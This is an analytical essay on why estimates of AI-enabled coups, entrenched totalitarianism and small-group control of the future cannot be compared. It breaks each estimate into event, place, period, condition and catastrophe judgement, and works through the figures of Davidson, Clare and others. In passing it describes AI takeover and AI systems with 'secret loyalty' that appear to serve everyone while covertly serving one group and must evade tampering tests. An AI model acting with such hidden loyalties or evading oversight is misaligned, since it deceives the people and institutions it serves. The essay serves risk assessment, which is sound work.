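# Why estimates of AI-enabled power concentration cannot be directly compared

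## What a probability of power concentration has to specify

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will let a small number of people hold far more power than anyone holds today, with no effective check on it. It includes coups in single countries, companies that outgrow the economies around them, and dictatorships that last for thousands of years. Several researchers and writers have estimated the probability of some version of it, and the estimates discussed here range from 0.3% to about 40%. Each estimate is for a particular event, in a particular place and over a particular period, and these differ from one estimate to the next, so the figures are not competing estimates of the same thing.

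### Why AI might concentrate power

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at the research centre Forethought, discussed this dependence in an early 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that even Vladimir Putin has to care what a fairly broad group thinks of him, because that group could replace him. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed orders, a ruler would lose that reason to compromise.

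Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, makes the same point about large undertakings in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone running something that large has to persuade many people that the work is acceptable. An AI workforce would need no persuading, and its owner could enlarge it by buying more computing power. Ordinary people would also lose the one valuable thing that is hard to take from them, labour they can withhold.

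Seizing a government does not always take many people. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and sixty deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967. Both groups still needed the rest of the army to stand aside. Hadshar cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats coups as coordination games in which plotters succeed by keeping everyone else from organising against them. Obedient machines would matter most where plotters cannot prevent that opposition, and in the years after a coup, when a ruler still needs people's cooperation.

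Another argument concerns tax revenue. Governments that live off oil often treat their citizens badly because they have little need for a productive population, and a government that lived off AI companies might do the same. Norway is a counterexample, which Hadshar discussed when Qureshi interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in December 2025. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived, or because oil never made up enough of its revenue to matter. Hadshar's rough figures put oil's share of revenue at 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Both explanations fit Norway, and an economy in which nearly all revenue came from AI would be far outside Norway's experience.

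These scenarios assume *alignment*, meaning that AI systems reliably pursue the goals that those who build or operate them intend. Without it, the concern becomes *AI takeover*, in which AI systems, rather than people, seize control against human wishes. Many of the scenarios also involve an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems that can do AI research build better systems, which do the research faster still. A company that reached this point a few months before its rivals might turn a small lead into an enormous one. Hadshar thinks that some routes to concentrated power need such an explosion, such as a company secretly building a robot army. Other routes do not need one, such as a head of state filling the armed forces with personally loyal AI systems bought from several evenly matched suppliers.

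Hadshar grants that power might stay where it is, since AI progress could level off, competition could put equally good systems in many hands, and almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, has an interest in preventing extreme concentration. But she argues that existing checks and balances developed around human workers acting at human speed, and that people often fail to coordinate even when they share an interest. She calls the probability of extreme concentration high enough to be very concerning, but her profile doesn't give a number.

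### What kind of number it is

Some probabilities are based on counts of past cases. An insurer can put the yearly chance of a house fire at one in a thousand because it has records of many houses, but nobody has such records for countries with automated armies. Davidson notes that the second half of the twentieth century saw more than 200 successful military coups, but they happened mostly outside mature democracies, and none of the plotters had advanced AI. A forecaster can start from that count, but must use judgement to extend it to a world with advanced AI.

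The published figures are therefore *subjective probabilities*, which measure how strongly a person believes that something will happen. One way to interpret such a number is through a choice between bets. Someone who gives an event a probability of 10% should not care whether a prize depends on the event or on drawing a red ball from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones. Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still choose different numbers, but each person's numbers must follow the rules of probability. For example, a coup followed by a thousand years of dictatorship cannot be more likely than a coup.

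These beliefs are also imprecise, as the people who hold them admit. Aird (2020) collected several dozen estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. They include estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who asks readers to rely only on their order of magnitude. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said of his own estimates, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." If forecasters are this unsure, a gap between 5% and 10% may mean very little, but a gap between 0.3% and 40% is too wide for imprecision alone to explain.

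Aird also cautions that many of the estimators had seen one another's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and that it is often hard to tell what somebody was estimating. He left out one researcher's figure because he could not tell whether it was the chance of harm or the chance that a risk of harm would exist. In another case he could not tell whether the author meant the next 100 years or the next 200, a difference that alone could roughly double a small probability.

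### The five parts of an estimate

An estimate of power concentration has to fix the event, the place or share of the world it covers, the period, the condition assumed, and the judgement that the outcome is catastrophic. Four of these fit into ordinary notation:

P(*E* happens in *S* during *T* | *C*)

A probability of power concentration is the probability that event *E* happens in place *S* during period *T*, given that condition *C* holds. This probability does not include a judgement about whether an outcome is catastrophic, because forecasters use that judgement to choose which outcomes to count.

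A hypothetical forecaster can show how much each part matters. She gives an 8% probability to an *AI-enabled coup* in the United States within 30 years, meaning that a small group uses AI to seize illegitimate control of the government, either from outside it or from the top. She assumes nothing about alignment, and she counts every such coup, however the new rulers behave. In what follows, her beliefs about the world stay the same while the question changes.

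**The event.** Suppose somebody asks her instead about *entrenchment*, in which a regime becomes so secure that it is likely to last for centuries or longer. She thinks one successful coup in four would lead to that, so her answer falls to 2%. Writers on the subject differ at least this much in what they count. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her longer article, that some people worry about one ruler or a handful, and others about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some count AI takeover as a form of power concentration. Some have deliberate power grabs in mind, and others economic forces that enrich a few people who never set out to rule. Hadshar's own definition requires a small number of people to make all the important decisions about the future, so a coup in one country, even a very powerful one, would not meet it.

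The wording of a question can change the answers even when two events sound nearly the same. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when labour would be fully automated, respondents to the same survey gave 2116.

**The place or share of the world.** The forecaster's answer rises to 20% if the question is whether such a coup will happen in at least one country, because there are more places where it could happen. It drops to 1% if one group must end up controlling every country. Widening the area can therefore raise or lower the probability, depending on whether the event has to happen *somewhere* in it or *everywhere*. Some authors write about a fraction of humanity's future, which can include space settlements that do not yet exist.

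**The period.** She says 3% if the period is ten years instead of thirty, because she expects the most dangerous systems to arrive later. An estimate that states no period could cover a decade or all of future history. Questions about entrenchment need to specify both the window in which the regime may arise and how long it must then survive.

**The condition.** A *conditional estimate* is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. The forecaster thinks alignment has an even chance of being solved. If it is, she puts the risk of a coup at 14%, because plotters would have reliable machines. If it is not, she says 2%, since plotters might fear that their own systems would turn on them. Her original figure is the average of the two:

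0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 2% = 8%

She could truthfully publish any of the three. Real forecasters' estimates vary even more. According to Aird's reading of some informal remarks, the AI researcher Rohin Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems working against humans at about 5%. The figure was about 10% if people concerned with the long-term future made no further effort to prevent such a catastrophe, and about 70% if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, though Shah was much less sure of that last number.

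An estimate that looks unconditional can also depend on unstated assumptions. Ord's figures account for the efforts he expects people to make against each risk. He says the figures would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual, but a reader who saw only the numbers could not tell which assumption he had made.

**The judgement of catastrophe.** Finally, suppose she wants to count only catastrophic coups, and thinks half of all coups would be catastrophic. Her 8% becomes 4%. A colleague could accept all her predictions about who would rule and how, but consider any illegitimate seizure of power a catastrophe and keep the 8%. Better forecasting would not settle this disagreement, because the two already agree about what will happen. Hadshar lists reasons someone might judge a coup less harshly: AI could make nearly everyone rich, and rulers who were certain of staying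 in power would have less reason to repress anybody. Hadshar does not find these reasons very persuasive but thinks they deserve some weight.

The changes also compound. If one coup in four still leads to entrenchment when the window is ten years, the forecaster's probability of an American coup in that decade that leads to an entrenched regime is a quarter of 3%, or 0.75%. Her probability of a coup in any country within thirty years is 20%, about 27 times as high, even though both numbers come from the same set of beliefs.

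### The published figures

Davidson gave his estimate in July 2025 in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*. The transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Stephen Clare published his estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), which also quotes an older one by the economist Bryan Caplan. Althaus responded to Clare with his own figure in *David Althaus's Shortform*. Two other estimates are Alexander's 30%, which raises the question of alignment, and one of about 40% for *small-group control of the future*, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about what happens to humanity, however they gained that power.

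In the table, "unstated" marks a part the author did not specify. A dash marks a part covered in the later section named in that row.

| Author and year | Event | Place or share | Period | Condition | Judgement of catastrophe | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, in The Cognitive Revolution, 2025 | "an AI-enabled coup" | United States | "Next 30 years" | Unstated | Unstated | "10% or something" |
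| Clare, for 80,000 Hours, 2024 | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage over rivals and entrenches its rule | All of the world, or a substantial part | "roughly the next century" | Unstated | As bad as extinction, or worse | 0.3% |
| Althaus, undated | A totalitarian or fanatical regime holds control indefinitely | "a non-trivial fraction of the universe" | Unstated | Unstated | "astronomical amounts of suffering" | "perhaps even more than 1%" |
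| Caplan, 2008, quoted by 80,000 Hours | "a world totalitarian government" emerges and lasts a thousand years or more | The world | The next thousand years | None ("unconditional") | Unstated, beyond the word "totalitarian" | 5% |
| Alexander | See "Whether the estimate assumes that alignment is solved" | – | – | – | – | 30% |
| Small-group control of the future | See "Estimates of a small group deciding the future" | – | – | – | – | About 40% |

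## Estimates of a successful coup in one country

The seizure of one country's government is the narrowest event in the table above and the easiest to forecast. Coups have happened hundreds of times, so a forecaster has past cases to reason from. People would also know if one had happened. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson says that plotters have to convince the whole army that they have already won, which they can't do in secret.

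Two people who disagree about the chance of a coup by 2055 could settle the matter that year by checking who commands the army and whether an election could still remove them, but nobody could check within a lifetime whether a regime will last a thousand years. Before 2055, the two could also watch for warning signs like those Davidson suggested on the Future of Life Institute podcast, which include the gap in capability between the leading AI company and everyone else, the share of government and military work done by AI, and how much courts and legislatures know about the way companies and officials use their most dangerous systems.

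A coup can succeed even if the new rulers later lose power. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government. Someone could have correctly predicted that coup while wrongly predicting that the dictatorship would be permanent.

### What counts as an AI-enabled coup

Davidson described the event most fully in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. As defined earlier, the event is the illegitimate seizure of one country's government, and they think even one person with advanced AI could carry it out. They define advanced AI as systems that surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for gaining power, such as strategic planning and weapons development, and that can do physical work by controlling robots. They expect the greatest danger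 to come from leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they think such a coup could happen in an established democracy.

They name three risk factors. *Singular loyalty* means AI systems openly obey one leader ahead of the law or the institution they work for. *Secret loyalty* means the systems appear to serve everybody while covertly serving one person or group. *Exclusive access* means a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else can. All three require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies rely on AI for important work.

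The definition covers both military and executive coups. In a military coup, officers seize power abruptly and illegally. In an *executive coup*, or self-coup, someone who already leads the government lawfully weakens the courts, the legislature and other checks until none of them is effective.

On his website, Davidson describes his subject as the use of superhuman AI to seize power over "a country, or even the world", but the probabilities he has given for a coup concern only the United States. He and his co-authors argue that a coup in the country that leads AI development could eventually give the coup's leaders control of all other countries. That would be a further event, less likely than the coup itself.

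### Davidson's two estimates

The 10% in the table above is Davidson's guess for the United States over 30 years. In the same answer, he said his figure would be "maybe around 2%" if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution.

Subtracting the 2% from the 10% would give AI's contribution only if the 10% covered every American coup in the period, with or without AI, but the question was about AI-enabled coups. Some of the coups behind the 2% would probably involve AI too, because a president trying to remove checks on presidential power would use whatever tools were available. Any that did not would add to the 10%. Davidson's overall probability of an American coup could therefore be anywhere from 10% to about 12%, and AI's contribution from eight to ten percentage points. Either way, he thinks AI makes a coup at least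 five times as likely.

Davidson gave political as well as technical reasons for the difference. He expected AI to keep improving quickly, perhaps faster than it had so far. He also saw almost no interest in the United States in regulating AI companies, and thought the country was doing a poor job of constraining its president, so his estimate is partly a forecast about American policy. He and his co-authors believe that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them started immediately. Someone who expected governments and companies to adopt them could share all of Davidson's views about the technology and still give a much lower estimate.

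On AXRP, Davidson again said 10% for the United States. He said he was plucking a number, called it "very made up", and put AI takeover at about the same level. Neither he nor the host, Daniel Filan, specified a time period. If he meant all of future history, the figure should be at least as high as the 30-year figure, and the two could be equal only if he expected almost no risk after those 30 years. They may be consistent, because he thinks the danger passes once a society has completed its transition to advanced AI. The AXRP number appears to be the latest estimate of a coup in one country from him or either co-author.

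### How he arrived at 10%

Filan asked Davidson why the figure was 10% and not higher or lower. Davidson began by saying it was fairly likely that very few companies would build superintelligent AI. The government could then take substantial control over how people use it. If it didn't, power would stay concentrated in the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also expects those executives to use AI to increase their own influence, at least a little. He said, for example, that Elon Musk was already altering the instructions given to the chatbot Grok so that it would promote political views Musk liked.

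Two further steps seemed less likely to him. An executive would have to decide to do something egregious. Some would find that a step too far, and by then the rest of the world might have introduced safeguards that made it hard to do. The attempt would also have to work. Armed forces would probably use hundreds of different AI systems, with people looking for signs of tampering, and the plotters would need to be confident that their own AI was not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Davidson would not put either step above 50%, and suggested 40% for each:

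0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Davidson called this 16% roughly 10%. The difference matters little because he had already called the number made up, but it also has a possible explanation. The product of the two steps equals the probability of a coup only if the fairly likely developments are certain to happen. If they had a 60% chance of all happening, the probability would be 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 9.6%. Davidson did not do this calculation, but it fits how he described the steps.

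The second 40% also has to be the chance that an attempt succeeds given that somebody has decided to make it. Executives would be less likely to try a plan they could see would fail, so actual attempts should succeed more often than plans chosen at random. A forecaster who multiplied by an estimate based only on technical difficulty would get too low an answer.

Small differences in the inputs change the result a lot. If each step has a 30% chance, the product is 9%, and if each has a 50% chance, it is 25%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 30% from 50% for the chance that some future chief executive will attempt a coup, so the calculation is most useful for showing which steps Davidson doubts.

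### Adding a second route

While explaining his figure, Davidson noticed that it might be too low. His two steps mostly described a coup led by a company, but a head of state could also attempt one. He said that perhaps he should add the probabilities of the two kinds of coup together.

For any two events *A* and *B*, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term corrects for double-counting the cases in which both events happen. Let *A* mean that somebody at an AI company would succeed in seizing power if no rival did so first, and let *B* mean the same for a head of state. Suppose each has a probability of 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance of at least one is 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%.

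Suppose there is a 10% chance that plotters in a company could seize control of a country, and a 10% chance that plotters in its government could. These possibilities are probably not independent. Very capable AI and weak oversight would help both groups, so if one could succeed, the other is more likely to be able to as well. If the chance that both could succeed were 5%, the chance that at least one could would be 15%. If the two always went together, it would be 10%. On the other hand, a company and a government that both wanted control might obstruct each other. If one group could succeed only when the other could not, the chance that at least one could would be 20%.

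Davidson did not give a separate probability for the government route, and he sees reasons why it could be more or less likely than the company route. A company has access to its best systems by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get the same advantage. But plotters at a company would have to hide what they had done from every test anyone might run, including tests invented years later, while a president could act openly and claim legitimate reasons.

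He did not revise the 10% after raising the point. If he had used the unrounded 16% for both routes and treated them as independent, he would have reached about 29%, almost three times his estimate. His reasoning is compatible with that figure, but he never endorsed one that high.

### What the historical record can show

Mature democracies almost never have coups, which is a reason to think even 10% is too high. Davidson and Forethought both give a total of more than 200 successful coups. Forethought takes this figure, for the years 1950 to 2010, from work by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Most of these coups took place in countries that combined elements of democracy and autocracy, and coups have become less common in recent decades.

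Estimates for the United States depend heavily on which countries a forecaster compares it with, as a rough calculation shows. The number of independent countries rose from under 100 to over 190 in those 61 years. If the average was 150, 200 coups come to about 2.2% per country per year. At that constant rate, a country would have nearly a 50% chance of at least one coup in 30 years. This is far too high for most countries, because many had no coups while others had several. Davidson's figure for the United States without AI is 2% for the whole 30 years, which makes sense only if other mature democracies are the right comparison.

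The United States has had no successful coup since its constitution took effect in 1789, but that record is too short to settle whether the chance of a coup in a 30-year period is closer to 2% or 10%. The record covers almost eight such periods. If the chance had been 2% in each of eight periods, the probability of no coups would be about 85%, compared with about 43% if the chance had been 10%. The absence of coups is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure.

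Davidson accepts that mature democracies have been robust to military coups, but replies that rulers depend on people whom AI could replace. American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted their help with a coup would be unlikely to get it. If machines that obeyed the president replaced these soldiers, the army would no longer have these loyalties, and the absence of past coups would be evidence about a different kind of army.

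Davidson makes a similar argument about civil servants. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, tried to dismiss large numbers of federal employees and met resistance, partly because the state still had to function. Davidson suggests that the dismissals would have been much easier if AI systems loyal to the president could have done the employees' jobs.

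This reply works only if AI can replace people completely. As long as AI only helps soldiers and officials do their work, a leader still needs them to cooperate, and the past remains a good guide. Davidson calls the change from helping people to replacing them "a bit of a phase shift". Someone who expects armies to need human soldiers for another 40 years could accept his whole argument about loyalty and still assign a low probability to a successful coup in the next 30.

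He and his co-authors also describe ways in which AI could make coups more likely before then. Job losses, international tension and disputes over new issues such as AI rights could cause political instability, which researchers have linked to coups. Tax revenue from AI companies could make governments less accountable, as oil has done in some countries. A mature democracy could then become the mixed kind of regime in which coups have been common, and the reassuring comparison would no longer apply.

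Automation could also make coups rarer. Armies could use AI systems that obey the law and refuse illegal orders from anyone, and Davidson thinks democracies with such systems could be much more secure than today's. Whether armies will choose such systems depends on future politics, which is hard to predict from a count of coups since 1950.

The historical objection is weaker for executive coups. Davidson says mature democracies have recently looked much less robust to these than to military coups, and Forethought lists Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as relatively mature democracies in which leaders have dismantled checks on their power. These cases suggest a higher starting estimate than the record of military coups does, but they don't show how much higher, because none of the three countries had been a democracy for as long as the United States.

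### Borderline cases

Executive coups are also much harder to recognise. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that nearly all the checks and balances disappeared over the following 10 to 20 years. Most observers considered the country authoritarian by 2020, but it is hard to say on which day a coup took place. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government pressured the media and changed the electoral system during the 2010s. Davidson compares such measures to hundreds of paper cuts, few of which are clearly outrageous on their own.

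He has classified these cases in more than one way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he treated the gradual removal of checks as a separate route to power, alongside military coups and the creation of new armed forces. In the Forethought report, he and his co-authors say that backsliding leads to an executive coup "in extreme cases". A forecaster using the report's wording has to decide which cases are extreme enough to count.

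Suppose that over 15 years an American president and a chosen successor filled the courts with allies, used AI to watch their opponents, and kept holding elections that the opposition could win in theory but never did. Two observers who agreed about everything that had happened could still disagree about whether it was a coup or severe backsliding, and therefore about whether the event to which Davidson gave 10% had occurred.

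It can be equally unclear whether a coup was *AI-enabled*. Davidson thinks that even the AI systems of 2025 could have made backsliding considerably worse by doing much of the work of surveillance and of policing what people post online, though they could not have given one person complete control. If AI only sped up a slide towards dictatorship that had already begun, the case might belong under his 10% or under the 2% he attributed to existing political trends.

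Legality does not settle these cases either. Davidson is unsure whether American law forbids a president from having military robots built to obey the president personally. Filan pointed out that if a president did this in an arguably legal way, the officials who resisted might be the ones staging a coup. Any definition that requires a seizure of power to be illegitimate therefore depends on a judgement that people would probably dispute during a constitutional crisis.

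A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might also gain extreme power without anyone breaking the law. It might grow faster than the rest of the country for so long that it came to own most of the country's resources, and it could effectively become the government by buying things. Forethought considered this case but left it out of its analysis. A forecast that counted only coups would also exclude it.

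In existing autocracies, it is less clear what counts as a coup. On AXRP, Davidson said China and Russia were at very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps. He called this "worryingly likely" and evidently considers it more likely than a coup in the United States, though he gave no percentage. When Filan asked what would follow from a coup in China, Davidson first said people would be less inclined to call it a coup, then said it would be an executive coup, and then said it might only be "cementing the system that already exists".

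If a ruler replaced officers and officials with obedient machines, this could arguably count as a coup, because those people's influence would pass to the ruler. The case against counting it is that the same person would rule before and after, under much the same laws, and outsiders might not be able to tell when the change had happened.

Whether a ruler using AI to cement existing power counts as a coup has a large effect on estimates that cover several countries. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to an AI-enabled coup in the United States, and 30% each to the rulers of China and Russia using AI to make their positions unassailable. If cementing counts as a coup and the three events are independent, the probability of at least one coup is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 56%. If cementing does not count, and she expects no other kind of coup in China or Russia, her estimate is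 10%.

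## Estimates of a regime that lasts indefinitely

A group that seizes a country can lose it within a few years, so some forecasters estimate the chance that AI will help a tyranny last indefinitely. Their probabilities are far lower than Davidson's 10% for an American coup, because such a regime would also have to survive everything that brought down earlier tyrannies.

### The case for counting only permanent regimes

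Most of these estimates concern *totalitarian* regimes, in which the state forces the whole population into complete subservience. Even short-lived ones have killed enormous numbers of people. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. But that regime fell, and later generations had a chance to build something better. A regime that never ended would remove that chance, which is why Clare compares it to extinction in his profile for 80,000 Hours.

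Ord makes a similar distinction in a passage that 80,000 Hours quoted in an earlier profile of the same problem. If a dystopia ends and leaves humanity's prospects intact, he calls it "a dark age in our story" and does not count it as an existential catastrophe. A regime that ends can still count if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, for instance by leaving people much more likely to go extinct than to recover. A tyranny of 300 years could therefore be an existential catastrophe even though one of 3,000 years might not be.

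The earlier profile put the risk much lower than Caplan's 5% because it counted only truly perpetual totalitarianism, and judged that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not meet that test. But Caplan's figure was for a world government that lasts a thousand years or more, so he could have agreed with the profile.

History gives some reason to expect tyrannies to end. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years. Popular resistance or rival factions have undermined other regimes, and some have softened when a leader died. Caplan pointed out on Econlib that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's. The Kim family, however, has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years and has twice passed power from father to son.

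It isn't clear how much the deaths of leaders matter. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they would have died of old age, but much can change when one who kept power for life dies. An immortal dictator would still have to deal with foreign enemies and rebels.

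### What "lock-in" means

Much of the literature calls this kind of permanence *lock-in*. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if how it would turn out in the long run was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose ten ideologies each have a 10% chance of governing the distant future. If one wins a war and its chance rises to 95%, the war has locked it in.

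The three authors define uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who knows far more than anyone alive and has watched millions of civilisations like ours, because an ordinary forecaster could become more certain just by reading a good book. If someone today says that an institution has a 50% chance of being very stable, they mean there is a 50% chance that this observer would confidently expect it to last.

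Ord defines lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. If a dictator could free everyone tomorrow but never will, change is possible but the outcome is entirely predictable. Their definition counts this as lock-in, but Ord's might not.

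They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a dictator who imposes a hasty opinion on everyone from a society that has thought about its values for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind. Human extinction also counts as lock-in, and so would a permanent guarantee of basic rights. Because entrenched tyranny is only one kind of lock-in, readers can infer little about its probability from a probability of lock-in unless the forecaster also specifies which values would be locked in.

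### Why permanence may be feasible

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would make it technically feasible to preserve a regime's goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Here, AGI means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

The first is that a regime could store its goals without losing any detail. Written constitutions leave gaps, and nobody can ask their authors about problems they never imagined. A regime with AGI could store an entire artificial mind that understood its founders' wishes and could judge new cases. It could protect the stored data by keeping several copies and going with the majority whenever they disagreed. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two of three copies fail is:

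3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of losing the majority is 0.03%, and it falls to about 0.001% with five copies. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the regime would have to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake or meteor could not destroy them all.

Second, the regime would need AI systems that kept pursuing those goals. It would have to solve alignment and guard against systems' values shifting as they learn. The regime could restart an unaltered copy of the original system whenever a difficult decision arose, and use it to check what newer systems were doing. A very cautious regime could even ban philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress to avoid situations its original values did not cover.

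Finally, the regime would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. The authors assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons or a rival power.

They consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid but are less sure about alignment and shifting values. Leaving aside possible encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

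None of this makes a permanent tyranny likely. The paper is mostly about what people could do with AGI, and its authors say that almost nobody might choose to create an institution they could not later change. Someone could accept the whole argument and still give a permanent tyranny a very low probability, because they expect that no group will achieve the necessary dominance or that any group that does will use it differently.

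### Clare's calculation

Clare's estimate does try to cover likelihood. He multiplied three probabilities, for a period of roughly a century:

- a 25% chance that AI or other future technologies make entrenchment technically possible
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use them for that purpose
- a 5% chance that they achieve a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to defeat or coerce all their rivals together, and successfully entrench their rule

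0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125

This comes to about 0.3%. Clare says he is pretty uncertain about all three inputs and invites readers to substitute their own.

The first input looks low compared with some other published views. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, cites a 90% chance of AGI by 2100 from the forecasting site Metaculus. Finnveden and his co-authors believe that AGI, if it arrives, has at least a 50% chance of making very long-lasting regimes feasible. Multiplying the two gives a first input of at least 45%, and using 45% would raise the final figure to about 0.6%.

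MacAskill would probably also raise the second input, the chance that somebody tries to control the long-term future once it becomes possible. He thinks an attempt is fairly likely because rulers have often tried to make their power or beliefs permanent. In the thirteenth century, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Longer lifespans would also give rulers a selfish reason to keep power, since they would enjoy its benefits for longer. If the second input is 75% and the first is 45%, the result is about 1.7%.

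The 5% reduces the estimate most. Clare defends it by listing the obstacles a would-be eternal dictator would face, including technical problems, fierce resistance and centuries of unforeseen change. He says the true figure could be much higher or lower. He also says his figure is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so someone who expects other countries to be complacent should choose a higher one.

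### The earlier version

When Althaus responded to Clare, the profile gave the probability of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely as about 1 in 30,000. That version multiplied a 10% chance that somebody invents an AI system that gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3% chance that the state that gets it first is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state can use it to entrench its rule perpetually:

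0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003

Going from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 330 is a ninetyfold increase. Without rounding, it is slightly more than a hundredfold.

In *Stable totalitarianism*, an audio edition of the profile, Clare (2024) says the profile was first published on 19 June 2024 and last updated on 29 October. 80,000 Hours said on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had updated the article in response to feedback. Clare also described the chance as "much less than 1%" in *Why Orwell would hate AI*, which 80,000 Hours published in August 2024. That description fits the first figure better than the second but does not rule out either.

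The first input rose by a factor of 2.5, the second by about 8 and the third by 5. A forecaster who reconsidered any one of these guesses might easily change it that much, but multiplied together, the changes raised the estimate roughly ninetyfold. If three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of five in the same direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 125.

The inputs also changed meaning. In the first version, the decisive advantage came first, and the 1% applied to a totalitarian state that already had it. In the second, the 5% covers both gaining the advantage and using it successfully. If one in five groups that tried gained a decisive advantage, the 5% would imply that a quarter of the groups that gained it went on to entrench themselves, 25 times the original 1%.

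The second version is also broader because it counts any "leader or group" that tries to entrench its rule, whereas the first required a totalitarian state. Its last step omits the word "perpetually", although the profile still defines stable totalitarianism as lasting many millennia or forever. Some of the increase may therefore come from counting more outcomes and some from thinking the same outcomes more likely, but how much comes from each cannot be determined from the two results.

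Clare's general picture of the risk was the same in both versions, and both put the probability below 1%. But the revision shows how little support there is for any particular number below 1%. Someone using the 0.3% to decide how much to spend on prevention should consider whether they would make the same decision if the estimate changed by the same amount again, in either direction.

### The multiple-stage objection

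Some critics think this kind of calculation is biased towards low answers. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

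Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by dividing it into stages. They forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, so they judge a candidate who has won four times as if he were still the outsider he was the previous summer. They leave out other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

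The software engineer Jeff Kaufman, whose work Yudkowsky had criticised, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that he had made every probability conditional, and had used a single path because he saw no other that was remotely as likely. He agreed that it is hard to properly imagine having been surprised several times in a row. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each step, and he said this works much better than guessing the total. He wanted to see more examples before calling the method a fallacy. One failed forecast is weak evidence, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen.

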